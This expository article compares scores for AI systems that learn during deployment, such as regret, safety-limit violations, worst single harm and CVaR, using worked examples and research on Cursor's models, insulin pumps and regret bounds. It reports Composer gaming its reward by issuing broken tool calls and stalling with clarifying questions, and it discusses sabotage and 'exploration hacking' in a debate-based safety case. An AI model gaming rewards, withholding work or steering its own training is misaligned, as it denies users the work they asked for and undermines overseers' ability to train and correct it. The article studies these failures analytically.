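# Regret, violations or worst single failure as scores for systems that learn while deployed

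## Learning while deployed, and why the choice of score matters

Most AI systems learn only before they are released. Their developers train them on stored data or in a simulator, freeze the numbers inside them (the weights), test the result and release it. The weights then stay the same until the developers train and release a new version. A smaller group of systems keeps learning during use, from the people who use them and the world they act on. These systems learn partly by making mistakes, and after release those mistakes affect people such as passengers, patients and programmers.

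Researchers judge these systems by several scores. Regret is the total reward a system missed while it learned. Other scores add up its breaches of a safety limit, record the worst harm it did in any one run, or estimate the chance that it never causes a disaster. These scores can rank the same systems in opposite orders. A company that adopts one of them as its target is therefore deciding, perhaps without noticing, which kind of mistake it will tolerate.

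### Why test results go stale

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that safety testing relies heavily on systems staying fixed after they are tested. Users then receive the same system that the tester examined, and the test report stays valid until the next version. The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its work. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, some users push back on refusals, usually for honest reasons, so a learning process that favours satisfied users makes the assistant more likely to comply. Although nobody has attacked the assistant, the refusal test results now apply only to an earlier version.

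This is a thought experiment, not based on measured drift. The mechanism is plausible because a model's training to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and further learning can overwrite it. By contrast, looking up a user's name from an earlier conversation does not change a chatbot's weights, and deleting the stored text undoes the effect. Developers have no equally reliable way to delete a habit from the weights.

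Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, dispute that frozen systems are simply safer. They acknowledge that developers can test a fixed system exhaustively before release, but argue that conditions change afterward: joints wear, demand shifts with the season, regulators change the rules, and the system's own actions alter the people and markets it deals with. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance. They say their argument depends on the system continuing to receive a trustworthy reward signal after release, because a failing sensor can corrupt what the system learns.

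### Products that learn from use

One of the best-documented cases is the Tab model from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that the model handled over 400 million requests a day and that the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one.

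Their account also illustrates two basic terms. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. Here the policy is the Tab model, and learning changes it. The *reward* is a number the developers assign to each action according to how well it served the task. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28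 per cent higher acceptance rate.

In this kind of training, the policy tries actions partly at random, which is called *exploration*, and the actions that earn a high reward become more likely. Exploration has to happen on live users because the method needs data from the current policy, and after each update the existing data comes from the previous one.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a coding model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests for serious regressions and ships the new version. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent.

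The same post describes two problems with the reward. At first the company threw away every example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. A discarded example could never earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Its rate of editing began to fall, which Cursor noticed through monitoring, and the company changed the reward. These errors did little harm, but they show how heavily the argument for continual learning depends on the word "trustworthy". Although the responses came from real users, the rule that converted them into rewards could still be exploited.

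An insulin pump's errors can physically harm its user. Insulet's Omnipod 5 adjusts its delivery every five minutes in response to current and predicted glucose levels, and it also learns over a longer period. Omnipod says the pump recalculates the user's baseline dose each time the user replaces the disposable Pod, based on the total daily insulin the user has actually received. In its advice on switching from other pumps, Omnipod explains that the calculation gives most weight to the last four or five Pods. The system has no history during the first Pod, so it limits maximum delivery more conservatively. After the first change, and at least 48 hours of wear, it can raise automated delivery to as much as four times the baseline.

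The pump can also learn from misleading data. It assumes that about half of a person's insulin comes from doses they trigger at meals. If they often forget those doses, the pump records low insulin use and can infer a baseline that is too low. It can compensate when glucose rises, but the baseline it learned is still wrong.

These products are exceptions. Behdin and colleagues say that throughout the history of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, the norm has been to train a system and then freeze it. They support this with examples rather than a count. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, worked that way, and so did the learned controllers used on stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. Besides Cursor Tab, their main counterexample is the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system for matching drivers with riders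 that learned from each match. After extensive trials in which Lyft alternated between the old and new policies, the system brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year.

Large language models mostly stay frozen as well. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models.

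In medicine, the barrier is partly legal. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, but that manufacturers generally lock them once they reach the market. The agency lets a manufacturer specify planned changes in advance, and approved changes within those limits need no further submission. China's regulator is stricter and does not let a device keep learning in clinical use at all, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The Omnipod 5 updates one number by a set formula and does not rewrite its own model.

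The boundary between frozen and learning systems is not sharp. Composer's weights stay fixed for some hours between releases, and each release goes through tests, so one could describe it as ordinary retraining at high speed. Such a system is best judged by how much harm can accumulate before somebody looks at the results and intervenes.

### Harm, and a limit on it

A bad Tab suggestion briefly distracts the user. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for research on safe learning, came with a more worrying example: a factory robot arm that learns to assemble widgets. Before it has learned anything, the arm may flail at random and hit a person standing nearby. A barrier around the arm solves that problem, but it doesn't help with a system that has to move among people to do its job.

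The standard mathematical model of such a learner is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states a system can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward. At each step the system observes its state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. An *episode* is one bounded run of the system, such as a trip, a patient visit or a coding task. K is the number of episodes, and the *horizon*, T, is the total number of decisions on which the system is judged.

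*Harm*, which many papers call cost, is a number that measures the damage in a step or an episode, separately from the reward. OpenAI explained the separation with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designers fix the fine in advance and set it too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. They can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training process raise the fine until the car meets it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper behind Safety Gym, adds that designers can't check before training what level of safety a given fine will produce. Even a fine that leads to safe driving by the end of training doesn't guarantee safe driving during it.

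The *harm limit* is the amount of harm per episode that the designers permit. Some papers apply the limit to expected harm, which is the average over chance outcomes, and others apply it to the harm that actually occurs. A car with an expected harm of 0.5 per trip meets a limit of 1 in the first sense but may still exceed it on a particular trip. A *constrained* Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with harm and a limit on expected harm added. Its solution is the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the limit.

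That definition identifies a good policy, but as Ray and colleagues point out, it does not settle how to judge the learning that leads to one. A system may end up with a safe policy after doing serious harm while learning it, and when the system learns in a factory or a clinic, that harm is part of the total damage. They therefore recommend counting everything the system does throughout training, as well as its behaviour in separate tests. Their own measure is the average harm over the whole of training.

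A weakness of using an average is that it assumes the system can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Some of it assumes that no action has irreversible effects. Other work assumes that the system starts afresh with each episode, as a car can in a simulator but not after hitting a cyclist on a real road. Behdin and colleagues, though enthusiastic about continual learning, raise a related objection to judging it by long-run average reward, because many real systems can fail irreversibly and the average can then hide important differences between them.

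### Three learners and their scores

An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Three learners, A, B and C, each run 1,000 episodes under a harm limit of 1 per episode.

- Learner A does harm 2 in 100 of its episodes and none in the other 900. It earns 200 less reward than a *reference policy*, the yardstick for comparison, which might be the best fixed policy or a human mentor.
- Learner B does harm 60 in one episode and none in the other 999. Its shortfall against the same reference policy is 100.
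- Learner C is very cautious. It does no harm at all, and its shortfall is 2,000.

| Score (lower is better) | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 200 | 100 | 2,000 | B, A, C |
| Strong violation | 100 | 59 | 0 | C, B, A |
| Weak violation | −800 | −940 | −1,000 | all three pass |
| Worst single harm | 2 | 60 | 0 | C, A, B |
| Average harm in the worst 1% of episodes | 2 | 6 | 0 | C, A, B |
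| Average harm in the worst 10% of episodes | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | C, B, A |

*Regret* is the reward that the reference policy would have earned minus the reward that the learner earned, summed over the horizon. B has the lowest regret of the three and C has by far the highest. Regret doesn't include harm here, because the example counts harm separately from reward. A team that selected only on regret would therefore ship B, the only learner that did harm of 60 in a single episode.

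*Strong violation* adds up the harm above the limit and gives no credit for episodes below it. A exceeds the limit by 1 in each of 100 episodes, for a total of 100, while B exceeds it once, by 59. C now ranks first, and B ranks ahead of A. Ranking B ahead of A is right if the numbers are repair bills, but hardly anyone would agree with it if harm 2 is a bruise and harm 60 is a death.

*Weak violation* is the same sum, except that safe episodes subtract from the total. The limit allows 1,000 units of harm over the whole run, and A causes 200, B 60 and C none. All three totals are negative, so all three pass. B passes because its 999 harmless episodes more than cancel the harmful one.

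Scoring by *worst single harm* reverses the order of A and B. This score doesn't depend on how often a harm occurs, so A would score 2 whether it did that harm in one episode or all 1,000.

The last two rows of the table give the average harm within the worst fraction of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk (*CVaR*). The worst 1 per cent of 1,000 episodes is ten episodes. A's worst ten each have harm 2, so they average 2, while B's are one episode of 60 and nine of zero, which average 6. At 10 per cent, A's average is still 2, but B's falls to 0.6 because its single disaster is averaged over 100 episodes. The two learners tie at 3 per cent, where B's 60 units over 30 episodes also average 2. The choice of fraction therefore determines which learner scores better, and the records of A and B give no basis for making that choice.

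Including harm in the reward does not solve the problem. Suppose the designers add a fixed penalty to the shortfall for each unit of harm. B then beats A whatever the size of the penalty, because its shortfall and total harm are both smaller. B also beats C until the penalty reaches about 32 per unit of harm (1,900 units of extra reward divided by 60 units of harm). The total penalty depends only on total harm, so a learner that did 0.06 units of harm in each of its 1,000 episodes, never coming near the limit, would receive the same penalty as B.

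The timing of the harm matters too. Suppose all of it fell within the first 200 episodes and the learners then stopped making those mistakes. A tester who examined only the three finished policies would find no harm in any of them. Average harm over the whole run, the measure Ray and colleagues favour, includes the early damage. It is 0.2 per episode for A, 0.06 for B and 0 for C, which also puts B ahead of A.

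The table omits the chance of never causing a *catastrophe*, meaning harm that no later good performance can make up for, because it can't be determined from one run. If harm of 60 counts as a catastrophe, B has caused one and A and C have not, but 1,000 episodes without a catastrophe don't show how likely one was in each episode.

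## Regret as total shortfall against a reference policy

Regret grew out of a gambling problem. A player faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts, plays one machine per turn and sees only what that machine pays. To find the best machine, the player has to spend some turns on worse ones. Mathematicians call this a *multi-armed bandit*, and in 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins introduced regret as a measure of how much payout a strategy loses by playing the worse machines. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, large technology companies now use bandit methods to recommend news, set prices and place advertisements.

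Let m be the average reward of the best action. Over a horizon of T decisions,

Regret(T) = T × m − E[total reward the learner earns in T decisions],

where E means the expected value. If an action pays Δ less than the best one on average, each use of it adds Δ to the regret. The same quantity is therefore

Regret(T) = the sum, over all actions, of Δ × (expected number of uses).

This second form multiplies the size of each shortfall by how often it occurs, so regret counts one shortfall of 1,000 the same as 1,000 shortfalls of 1. Because it uses expected values, regret also does not reflect how much results vary by chance between runs.

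A trip or a patient visit contains many decisions, and the early ones shape the later ones, so for episodes theorists compare whole policies. Let V_ref(s) be the expected total reward of an episode that starts in state s and follows the reference policy, and let V_i(s) be the same for the policy the learner uses in episode i. If episode i starts in state s_i, then over K episodes

Regret(K) = the sum, for i = 1 to K, of V_ref(s_i) − V_i(s_i).

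Both policies start each episode from the same state. So if the learner breaks something in episode 3 and it stays broken, the reference policy also starts episode 4 with it broken, and the formula doesn't count the lasting damage.

Zero regret would require knowing the best policy from the start. Theorists aim instead for *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T. The average shortfall per decision then goes to zero, although the total may grow without limit.

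### How upper confidence bounds work

The best-known way to achieve sublinear regret is an algorithm called *upper confidence bounds*, or UCB. It gives each action a score, the index, equal to the highest average reward that the action could plausibly have given the data so far. It then takes the action with the highest index. For rewards between 0 and 1, one standard version is

index = average reward so far + √(ln T / N),

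where N is the number of times the learner has used the action. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks with use. After any given number of uses, the chance that an action's true average lies above its index is at most 1/T². An action can therefore have the top index for two reasons: it has paid well, or the learner has seldom tried it.

Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips, can take the road, the park or the stairs, and is rewarded for punctuality. To keep the arithmetic simple, the road always gives a reward of 0.8, the park 0.5 and the stairs 0, but the robot doesn't know this. An untried route has an infinite index, so the robot tries each route once in its first three trips. The next five trips go as follows.

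| Trip | Index of road | Index of park | Index of stairs | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.65 | 2.15 | road |
| 5 | 2.32 | 2.65 | 2.15 | park |
| 6 | 2.32 | 2.02 | 2.15 | road |
| 7 | 2.04 | 2.02 | 2.15 | stairs |
| 8 | 2.04 | 2.02 | 1.52 | road |

On trip 7 the robot tries the stairs again, even though they gave no reward the first time, because a single trial is weak evidence. It takes them again on trips 17, 37 and 82. After 100 trips it has used the road 79 times, the park 16 times and the stairs 5 times. Its total reward is 71.2, while a robot that always took the road would have got 80. The regret is the difference, 8.8. The park trips each fell 0.3 short of the road, which adds 16 × 0.3 = 4.8, and the stairs trips each fell 0.8 short, which adds 5 × 0.8 = 4.

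With a horizon of 10,000 trips, the same algorithm takes the park 85 times and the stairs 14 times, for a regret of 36.7. The total has roughly quadrupled, but the average per trip has fallen from 0.088 to below 0.004.

Any learner that must have sublinear regret in every possible world has to try every action, including the stairs, unless it can learn about one action by using another or has information from elsewhere. A learner that never tries the stairs cannot distinguish a world where they give a reward of 0 from one where they give 1. In the second world it loses at least 0.2 on every trip, so its regret grows linearly. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that any policy that does reasonably well on all such problems must keep trying each inferior action, with the number of trials growing with the logarithm of T.

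Accepting this loss is sensible when choosing news stories or advertisements, but not when controlling a robot that may fall down the stairs onto someone. The proof offers no protection against such an accident because it assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1.

### What the reference policy decides

The robot's regret of 8.8 depends on comparing it with a robot that always takes the road. The same behaviour has a regret of −21.2 against a robot that always takes the park, which would have earned 50, and 23.8 against a robot that knows a shortcut worth 0.95 per trip.

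A regret bound is only as reassuring as its reference policy is good. A shop's pricing system can have almost no regret against the best fixed price and still earn much less than one that charges more at weekends. A driving system with zero regret against an average human driver earns the same total reward as that driver, whose crashes lower that total. If the reference is the best policy in some large set, the developers need a reason other than the regret bound to believe that the set contains a good one.

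Matching a weak reference policy is easy and proves little. Low regret against a stronger one is more impressive but harder to achieve, and the learner usually needs more data and exploration.

### The argument from low stakes

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, argued in 2021 for choosing a strong reference policy and still relying on regret. He limited this argument to a *low-stakes setting*, in which no small number of decisions matters much. It requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or to seize resources from people. If they try, the developers have time to retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

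Under that assumption, developers do not need to foresee every difficult situation, because they can keep training the system on the decisions that arise. When the world changes, the system may perform badly for a while, but each bad decision does little harm and retraining corrects the behaviour. Average performance over a long period is therefore what matters, and regret measures this. The main remaining problem is to give the system the right objective.

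Christiano's reference is an *aligned* system, which is about as capable as the real system but does what people want. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility (overall value) if the system outputs y at decision t and the aligned system makes every later decision. If the aligned system would output aₜ and the real system outputs yₜ, the loss from decision t is Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ).

Uₜ(yₜ) and Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁) describe the same course of events, in which the real system makes the decisions through t and the aligned system makes the rest. The intermediate terms therefore cancel when the losses are added, and the sum is the value of aligned decisions throughout minus the value of what actually happened. Suppose aligned decisions throughout would have been worth 100, and the total value still possible after each of three actual decisions is at best 100, 98 and 97. The losses are 0, 2 and 1, which add up to 3.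 Because U includes all later consequences, the loss for a decision includes all the permanent damage it causes. This avoids the flaw in the episodic formula, which makes the reference policy start from the state the learner has already damaged.

The bound also depends on ρ, the largest loss one decision can cause, and on the latency k, the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. Christiano's goal is a total loss of order ρk√T. This omits a constant factor, which is taken to be 1 in the following figures.

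| ρ | k | T | ρk√T | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

At 10,000 decisions the bound gives no information, since a system that got every decision wrong would also lose 10,000. It becomes useful only when T exceeds k². At a million decisions, it limits the loss to a tenth of the maximum. At a hundred million, the limit is ten times larger but only a hundredth of the maximum.

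If one decision can destroy all 1,000,000 units of value in the middle row, ρ is 1,000,000 and the bound becomes 1,000,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 billion, which is 100,000 times the value at stake. The bound can't fall below ρ however long the system runs, because k and √T are never less than 1. Christiano says the bound is meaningful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

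At the request rate and update time that Cursor reports for its Tab model, k is at least 25 million. Taken literally, the formula ρk√T would start to constrain the model only after k² requests, which would take more than 4,000 years at that rate. But the formula is looser than it has to be. Suppose k separate learners take turns, each answering every kth request. Each gets its feedback before its next turn and faces only T/k decisions, so each loses about ρ√(T/k) and together they lose about ρ√(kT). That bound becomes informative once T exceeds k, after about two hours. Running 25 million copies of Tab would be impractical, but the comparison shows that ρk√T is more useful for identifying what affects regret (the loss from one decision and the speed of correction) than for forecasting it.

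A system can do harm even when the stakes of each decision are low. Christiano describes a world in which laws and institutions slow down every big change, so no single decision can do much. An AI could still make things worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. If its objective rewards those steps, retraining will reinforce them, and the regret measured by that objective will be low.

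### Convex losses and imperfect objectives

Christiano admits that the proof behind the √T has a gap. The proof concerns *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on recent examples. The proof holds only if the loss is *convex*, meaning that a graph of the loss against the weights is shaped like a bowl.

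Let w be the reference weights, wₜ the learner's weights at decision t, and gₜ the slope of the loss at wₜ. The learner updates its weights to wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ, where η is the step size.

1. In a bowl, the learner's shortfall at decision t is at most gₜ·(wₜ − w), the amount one would predict by extending the slope in a straight line to w.
2. The step reduces the squared distance to w by twice η times that same amount, less a correction of η² times the squared slope. Large shortfalls therefore push the learner towards the reference.
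3. The distance cannot fall below zero. If it starts at D and no slope is steeper than G, the total shortfall is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.
4. With η = D/(G√T), this comes to DG√T. G grows in proportion to ρ.

The first step does not hold for neural networks because their loss is not convex. The slope at the current weights may point away from the reference weights, so an update after a large shortfall need not bring the learner any closer to them.

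Christiano argues heuristically that if training fails to find the best weights, it probably handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. He also considers the known experiments consistent with a bound of this kind. This is a reasonable guess about typical behaviour, but it changes the reference policy. A company may be able to leave the work to people, who may do better than the best network it can train. A system with no regret against that network could still be a bad replacement for them.

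The argument also assumes a perfect objective. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the true utilities, since the effects of some decisions only become clear years later. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied a common substitute, a reward function learned from data. They proved that a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow a policy trained on that reward to have high regret. This happens mainly because optimisation changes what the policy does and takes it into situations where the data contained little information about the reward. Continued training on fresh decisions reduces this problem, provided somebody can judge those decisions correctly.

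Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, put an imperfect objective into the bound itself. Writing mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, they sketch how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant won't sabotage its work. The developer trains the assistant through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge that simulates human judgement decides who wins. Training continues during use. Even if it succeeds, they expect wrong answers in some fraction ε′ of cases, and they suggest a bound of order

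ρk√T + ρε′T.

With the new term, the bound is no longer sublinear. If ρ = 1, k = 100 and the error rate is 1 per cent, the term adds 10,000 to the bound of 100,000 at a million decisions. At a hundred million decisions, the two terms are equal, at a million each. Beyond that, the term for errors in the objective is larger, and the bound on average loss approaches 0.01 per decision instead of zero.

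Buhl and colleagues therefore need a second argument, about how much harm a limited number of errors can do. In their scenario, the assistant works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. They assume pessimistically that every error is as harmful as possible, and argue that sabotage would still take more bad actions than the assistant could fit into one run. The argument holds only if separate runs can't coordinate, and more training might teach the system to do the same damage in fewer actions.

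Buhl and colleagues identify another gap, which concerns exploration. UCB's formula ensures that it tries every action, but a language model's exploration depends on the model itself, which might avoid a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. They call this *exploration hacking* and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. They conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques, and that it fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can cause great harm.

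### A bound on the total and the next decision

Even if none of these gaps existed and a developer had a proven bound, it would not guarantee that the system's next answer is correct. In an online exchange with Christiano, a critic first suggested training the system until it had made nearly all the mistakes the bound permits, so that few could remain after release. Christiano replied that this was infeasible because the developers would have to know the exact bound and find every kind of mistake the system could make.

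The critic then pointed out that if the system's regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, the bound allows it to get the next 1,000 questions wrong. Asking the same question several times proves nothing, because all the answers could be among those 1,000 errors. The table gives a worse example, in which a system makes 900,000 perfect decisions followed by 100,000 completely wrong ones, and its total loss stays within the bound for a million decisions.

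Christiano accepted that 1,000 bad results in a row were possible, but answered that a developer who needs one good result can run the task 1,001 times, which would probably be a tiny part of the whole training effort. The task he had in mind was searching for an input that makes another AI system misbehave. If the search fails 1,000 times and then succeeds, the developers have found the flaw. A search that fails 10 per cent of the time wastes 10 per cent of the tests, which is very different from a system doing something terrible 10 per cent of the time.

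This is a good answer for tasks that people can repeat, where failures are harmless and successes recognisable, as is often the case in laboratory testing. Driving past a pedestrian has none of these features. Christiano conceded in the same exchange that a system can perform arbitrarily badly after release until it learns from corrective data, and that after a catastrophic failure there will usually be no chance to correct it. The bound allows a run of errors at any time, which is tolerable because the stakes are assumed to be low.

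### Giving catastrophes their true weight

A defender of regret can reply that these examples use the wrong reward. If a death is far worse than a late delivery, the reward should reflect that, and a policy that risks deaths will then have high regret. The foundation for this view is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 proof that anyone whose choices between gambles obey certain consistency rules acts as if maximising expected utility. On this view, someone who adds a separate safety score to the utility function is either counting the harm twice or admitting that the function was wrong.

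The defence answers some of the earlier objections. The comparison of learners A, B and C used a fixed penalty per unit of harm, which treats one disaster like many small harms with the same total. The designer of a utility function can instead make the disaster count for far more. This is hard to fault as an account of which outcomes are preferable, but the defence is weaker for regret bounds and learning algorithms, which have to do more than rank outcomes.

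The bound allows a loss of ρk√T. If the reward accounts for catastrophes, ρ must be at least the loss from one. With k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the bound then allows a loss equivalent to at least 100,000 catastrophes. No choice of k or T brings it below one, so the theorem can't assure the designer that the system will avoid catastrophe, which is what matters most.

The effect on the delivery robot is stranger, because it explores the stairs more when an accident there counts as a large loss. Suppose the loss is 1,000,000. Rewards now span a range of about a million instead of 1, and standard UCB multiplies its bonus by the same factor. Over 10,000 trips, every route's bonus stays above 30,000, far more than the difference of 0.8 between the road and the stairs. As long as no accident happens, the robot divides its trips almost evenly and takes the stairs over 3,300 times instead of 14. One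 accident moves only about 25 of those trips to other routes, since a loss of a million averaged over about 3,300 trips is only about 300 per trip. Versions of UCB that adapt to the variation they observe need fewer trials, but the number of trials in their guarantees still grows with the size of the worst loss.

This happens because a learner gets little information about rare losses from experience. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* analyzes this problem for a car learning to overtake. The reward is between −1 and 1 for an accident-free attempt and −r for an accident, which has probability p. Accidents therefore lower the expected reward by about pr. If pr is small, the learner may accept more accidents to overtake successfully more often, so r has to be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the reward is then about pr², which is larger than r.

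*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) uses an example accident probability of one in a billion. If the penalty r for an accident is ten billion, accidents lower the expected reward by 10, enough to outweigh any gain from overtaking. The variance of the reward is then about 100 billion, so the car would need around 100 billion attempts to estimate its average reward to within 1. It would need a billion attempts on average just to see one accident.

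Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, find the same difficulty throughout the development of self-driving cars. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Nearly all other miles add noise to the training signal and almost no information about safety. Under a simplifying assumption, they prove that if one sample in a million is a critical event, an estimate learned from all the data has at least a million times the variance of one learned from the critical events alone.

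That result also suggests a partial solution for the defender. Developers can train on critical events, including near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show the learner how a crash can be avoided. They can also create dangerous situations in a simulator. Liu and Feng caution that critical events are hard to define, and that the usual methods of sampling rare events fail in traffic with many road users. Even where such methods work, the knowledge about rare losses comes from the developers' choice of data, not from the regret score.

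Work on catastrophes in learning theory also requires outside knowledge. *Learning with catastrophes* observes that ordinary machine learning usually can't reliably avoid a catastrophe without strong statistical assumptions. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* gives a bandit learner two things that UCB lacks: estimates of how often it should check for catastrophes, which may be too high but not by too much, and at least one action that carries no risk.

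The 2016 driving paper takes safety out of the learned part of the system. Its car learns what to aim for, such as a speed, a position in the lane and which vehicles to let pass. A separate planner, which does not learn, turns those aims into a path and rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position. Expected reward still governs comfort and strategy, where mistakes are frequent and minor enough to learn from. The planner needs no estimate of how often accidents happen, but it needs correct rules and good predictions of what other drivers will do. A defender of expected utility can fairly say that the designers chose this arrangement because it has the better expected outcome. They made that judgement before the car began to learn, using knowledge the car could have gained only by crashing.

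## Why low expected regret can hide rare, very large losses

The formulas for regret given so far average over all the ways a run could go, but a company that deploys a learner gets only one run. The regret of that run is random because it depends on how often the learner actually uses each inferior action. Most theorems bound only the mean of this regret, while others also give a level that it stays below with probability 1 − δ. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) points out that such a bound describes only one point of the distribution, for a δ that the user has to choose in advance. The bound doesn't limit how large regret can be in the remaining runs.

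### One bad trip

Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example has only two routes, the road and the park, whose average rewards are still 0.8 and 0.5. This time, each trip's reward is normally distributed around its route's average, with a standard deviation of 1. For this kind of noise, the standard bonus in the UCB index on trip t is √(2 ln t / N), where N is again the number of trips by that route.

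If the first trip by road goes very badly, the road's index will be low. Until the robot takes the road again, the index rises only as fast as √(2 ln t), which is extremely slow, so the robot keeps using the park. The table shows how long the robot avoids the road, assuming that the park always gives exactly 0.5.

| Reward on first road trip | Robot next takes the road on trip | Loss by then | Chance of a first reward this low | Same chance if the standard deviation is really 2 |
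|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 60 | 18 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 12 |
| −3 | 740 | 220 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 35 |
| −4 | 28,000 | 8,500 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 120 |
| −4.75 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 360 |

A typical run of a million trips has a regret of about 92. In the last row, one trip leads to a regret of 300,000. In a clinical trial that assigns treatments this way, the abandoned route would correspond to the better drug. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) give this as a reason to study more than mean regret, since a run with large regret can expose many patients to the worse treatment.

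Early good luck does far less damage. If the park does unusually well at first, the robot takes it more often, and the extra trips pull the park's average back towards 0.5. The park could look better than the road for a million trips only if hundreds of thousands of results were lucky. When the robot wrongly abandons a route, the error lasts much longer, because the robot stops collecting the data that would correct it.

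### Where the 1/x tail comes from

Fan and Glynn (2023) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that this weakness is general. They study algorithms whose expected regret matches Lai and Robbins's lower bound, including the constant in front of log T. For normal noise and many other continuous reward distributions, the chance that regret exceeds x falls roughly as 1/x for x up to the order of T, with the exponent approaching −1 as the horizon grows. Between the second and last rows of the table, the loss grows by a factor of about 1,350 while the chance falls by a factor of about 5,000, which corresponds to an exponent of about −1.2.

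The tail cannot be much heavier than this. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity exceeds x is at most its mean divided by x, and here the mean is of order log T. To show that the tail is also no lighter, Fan and Glynn compare the real world with an imaginary one. For the robot, the argument is as follows.

1. Imagine a world in which the road's average is m, somewhere below the park's 0.5. An algorithm with the lowest possible expected regret takes the road there only about n = 2 ln T / (0.5 − m)² times.
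2. In the real world, n trips by road can look just as bad by chance. The probability is about exp(−n(0.8 − m)²/2).
3. Substituting n turns this into T^(−q), where q = ((0.8 − m)/(0.5 − m))².
4. If m is 0, q is 2.56. If m is −5, q is 1.11, and as m falls further q approaches 1.

The chance of losing an amount proportional to T is therefore at least about 1/T. The most likely cause is a single terrible road trip. Over a million trips, m = −5 requires only one such trip, which is far more probable than the roughly 110 road trips averaging zero that m = 0 requires. Fan and Glynn prove that even in runs with very large regret, the observed averages of the inferior actions are close to their true values, so the system must have underestimated the best action.

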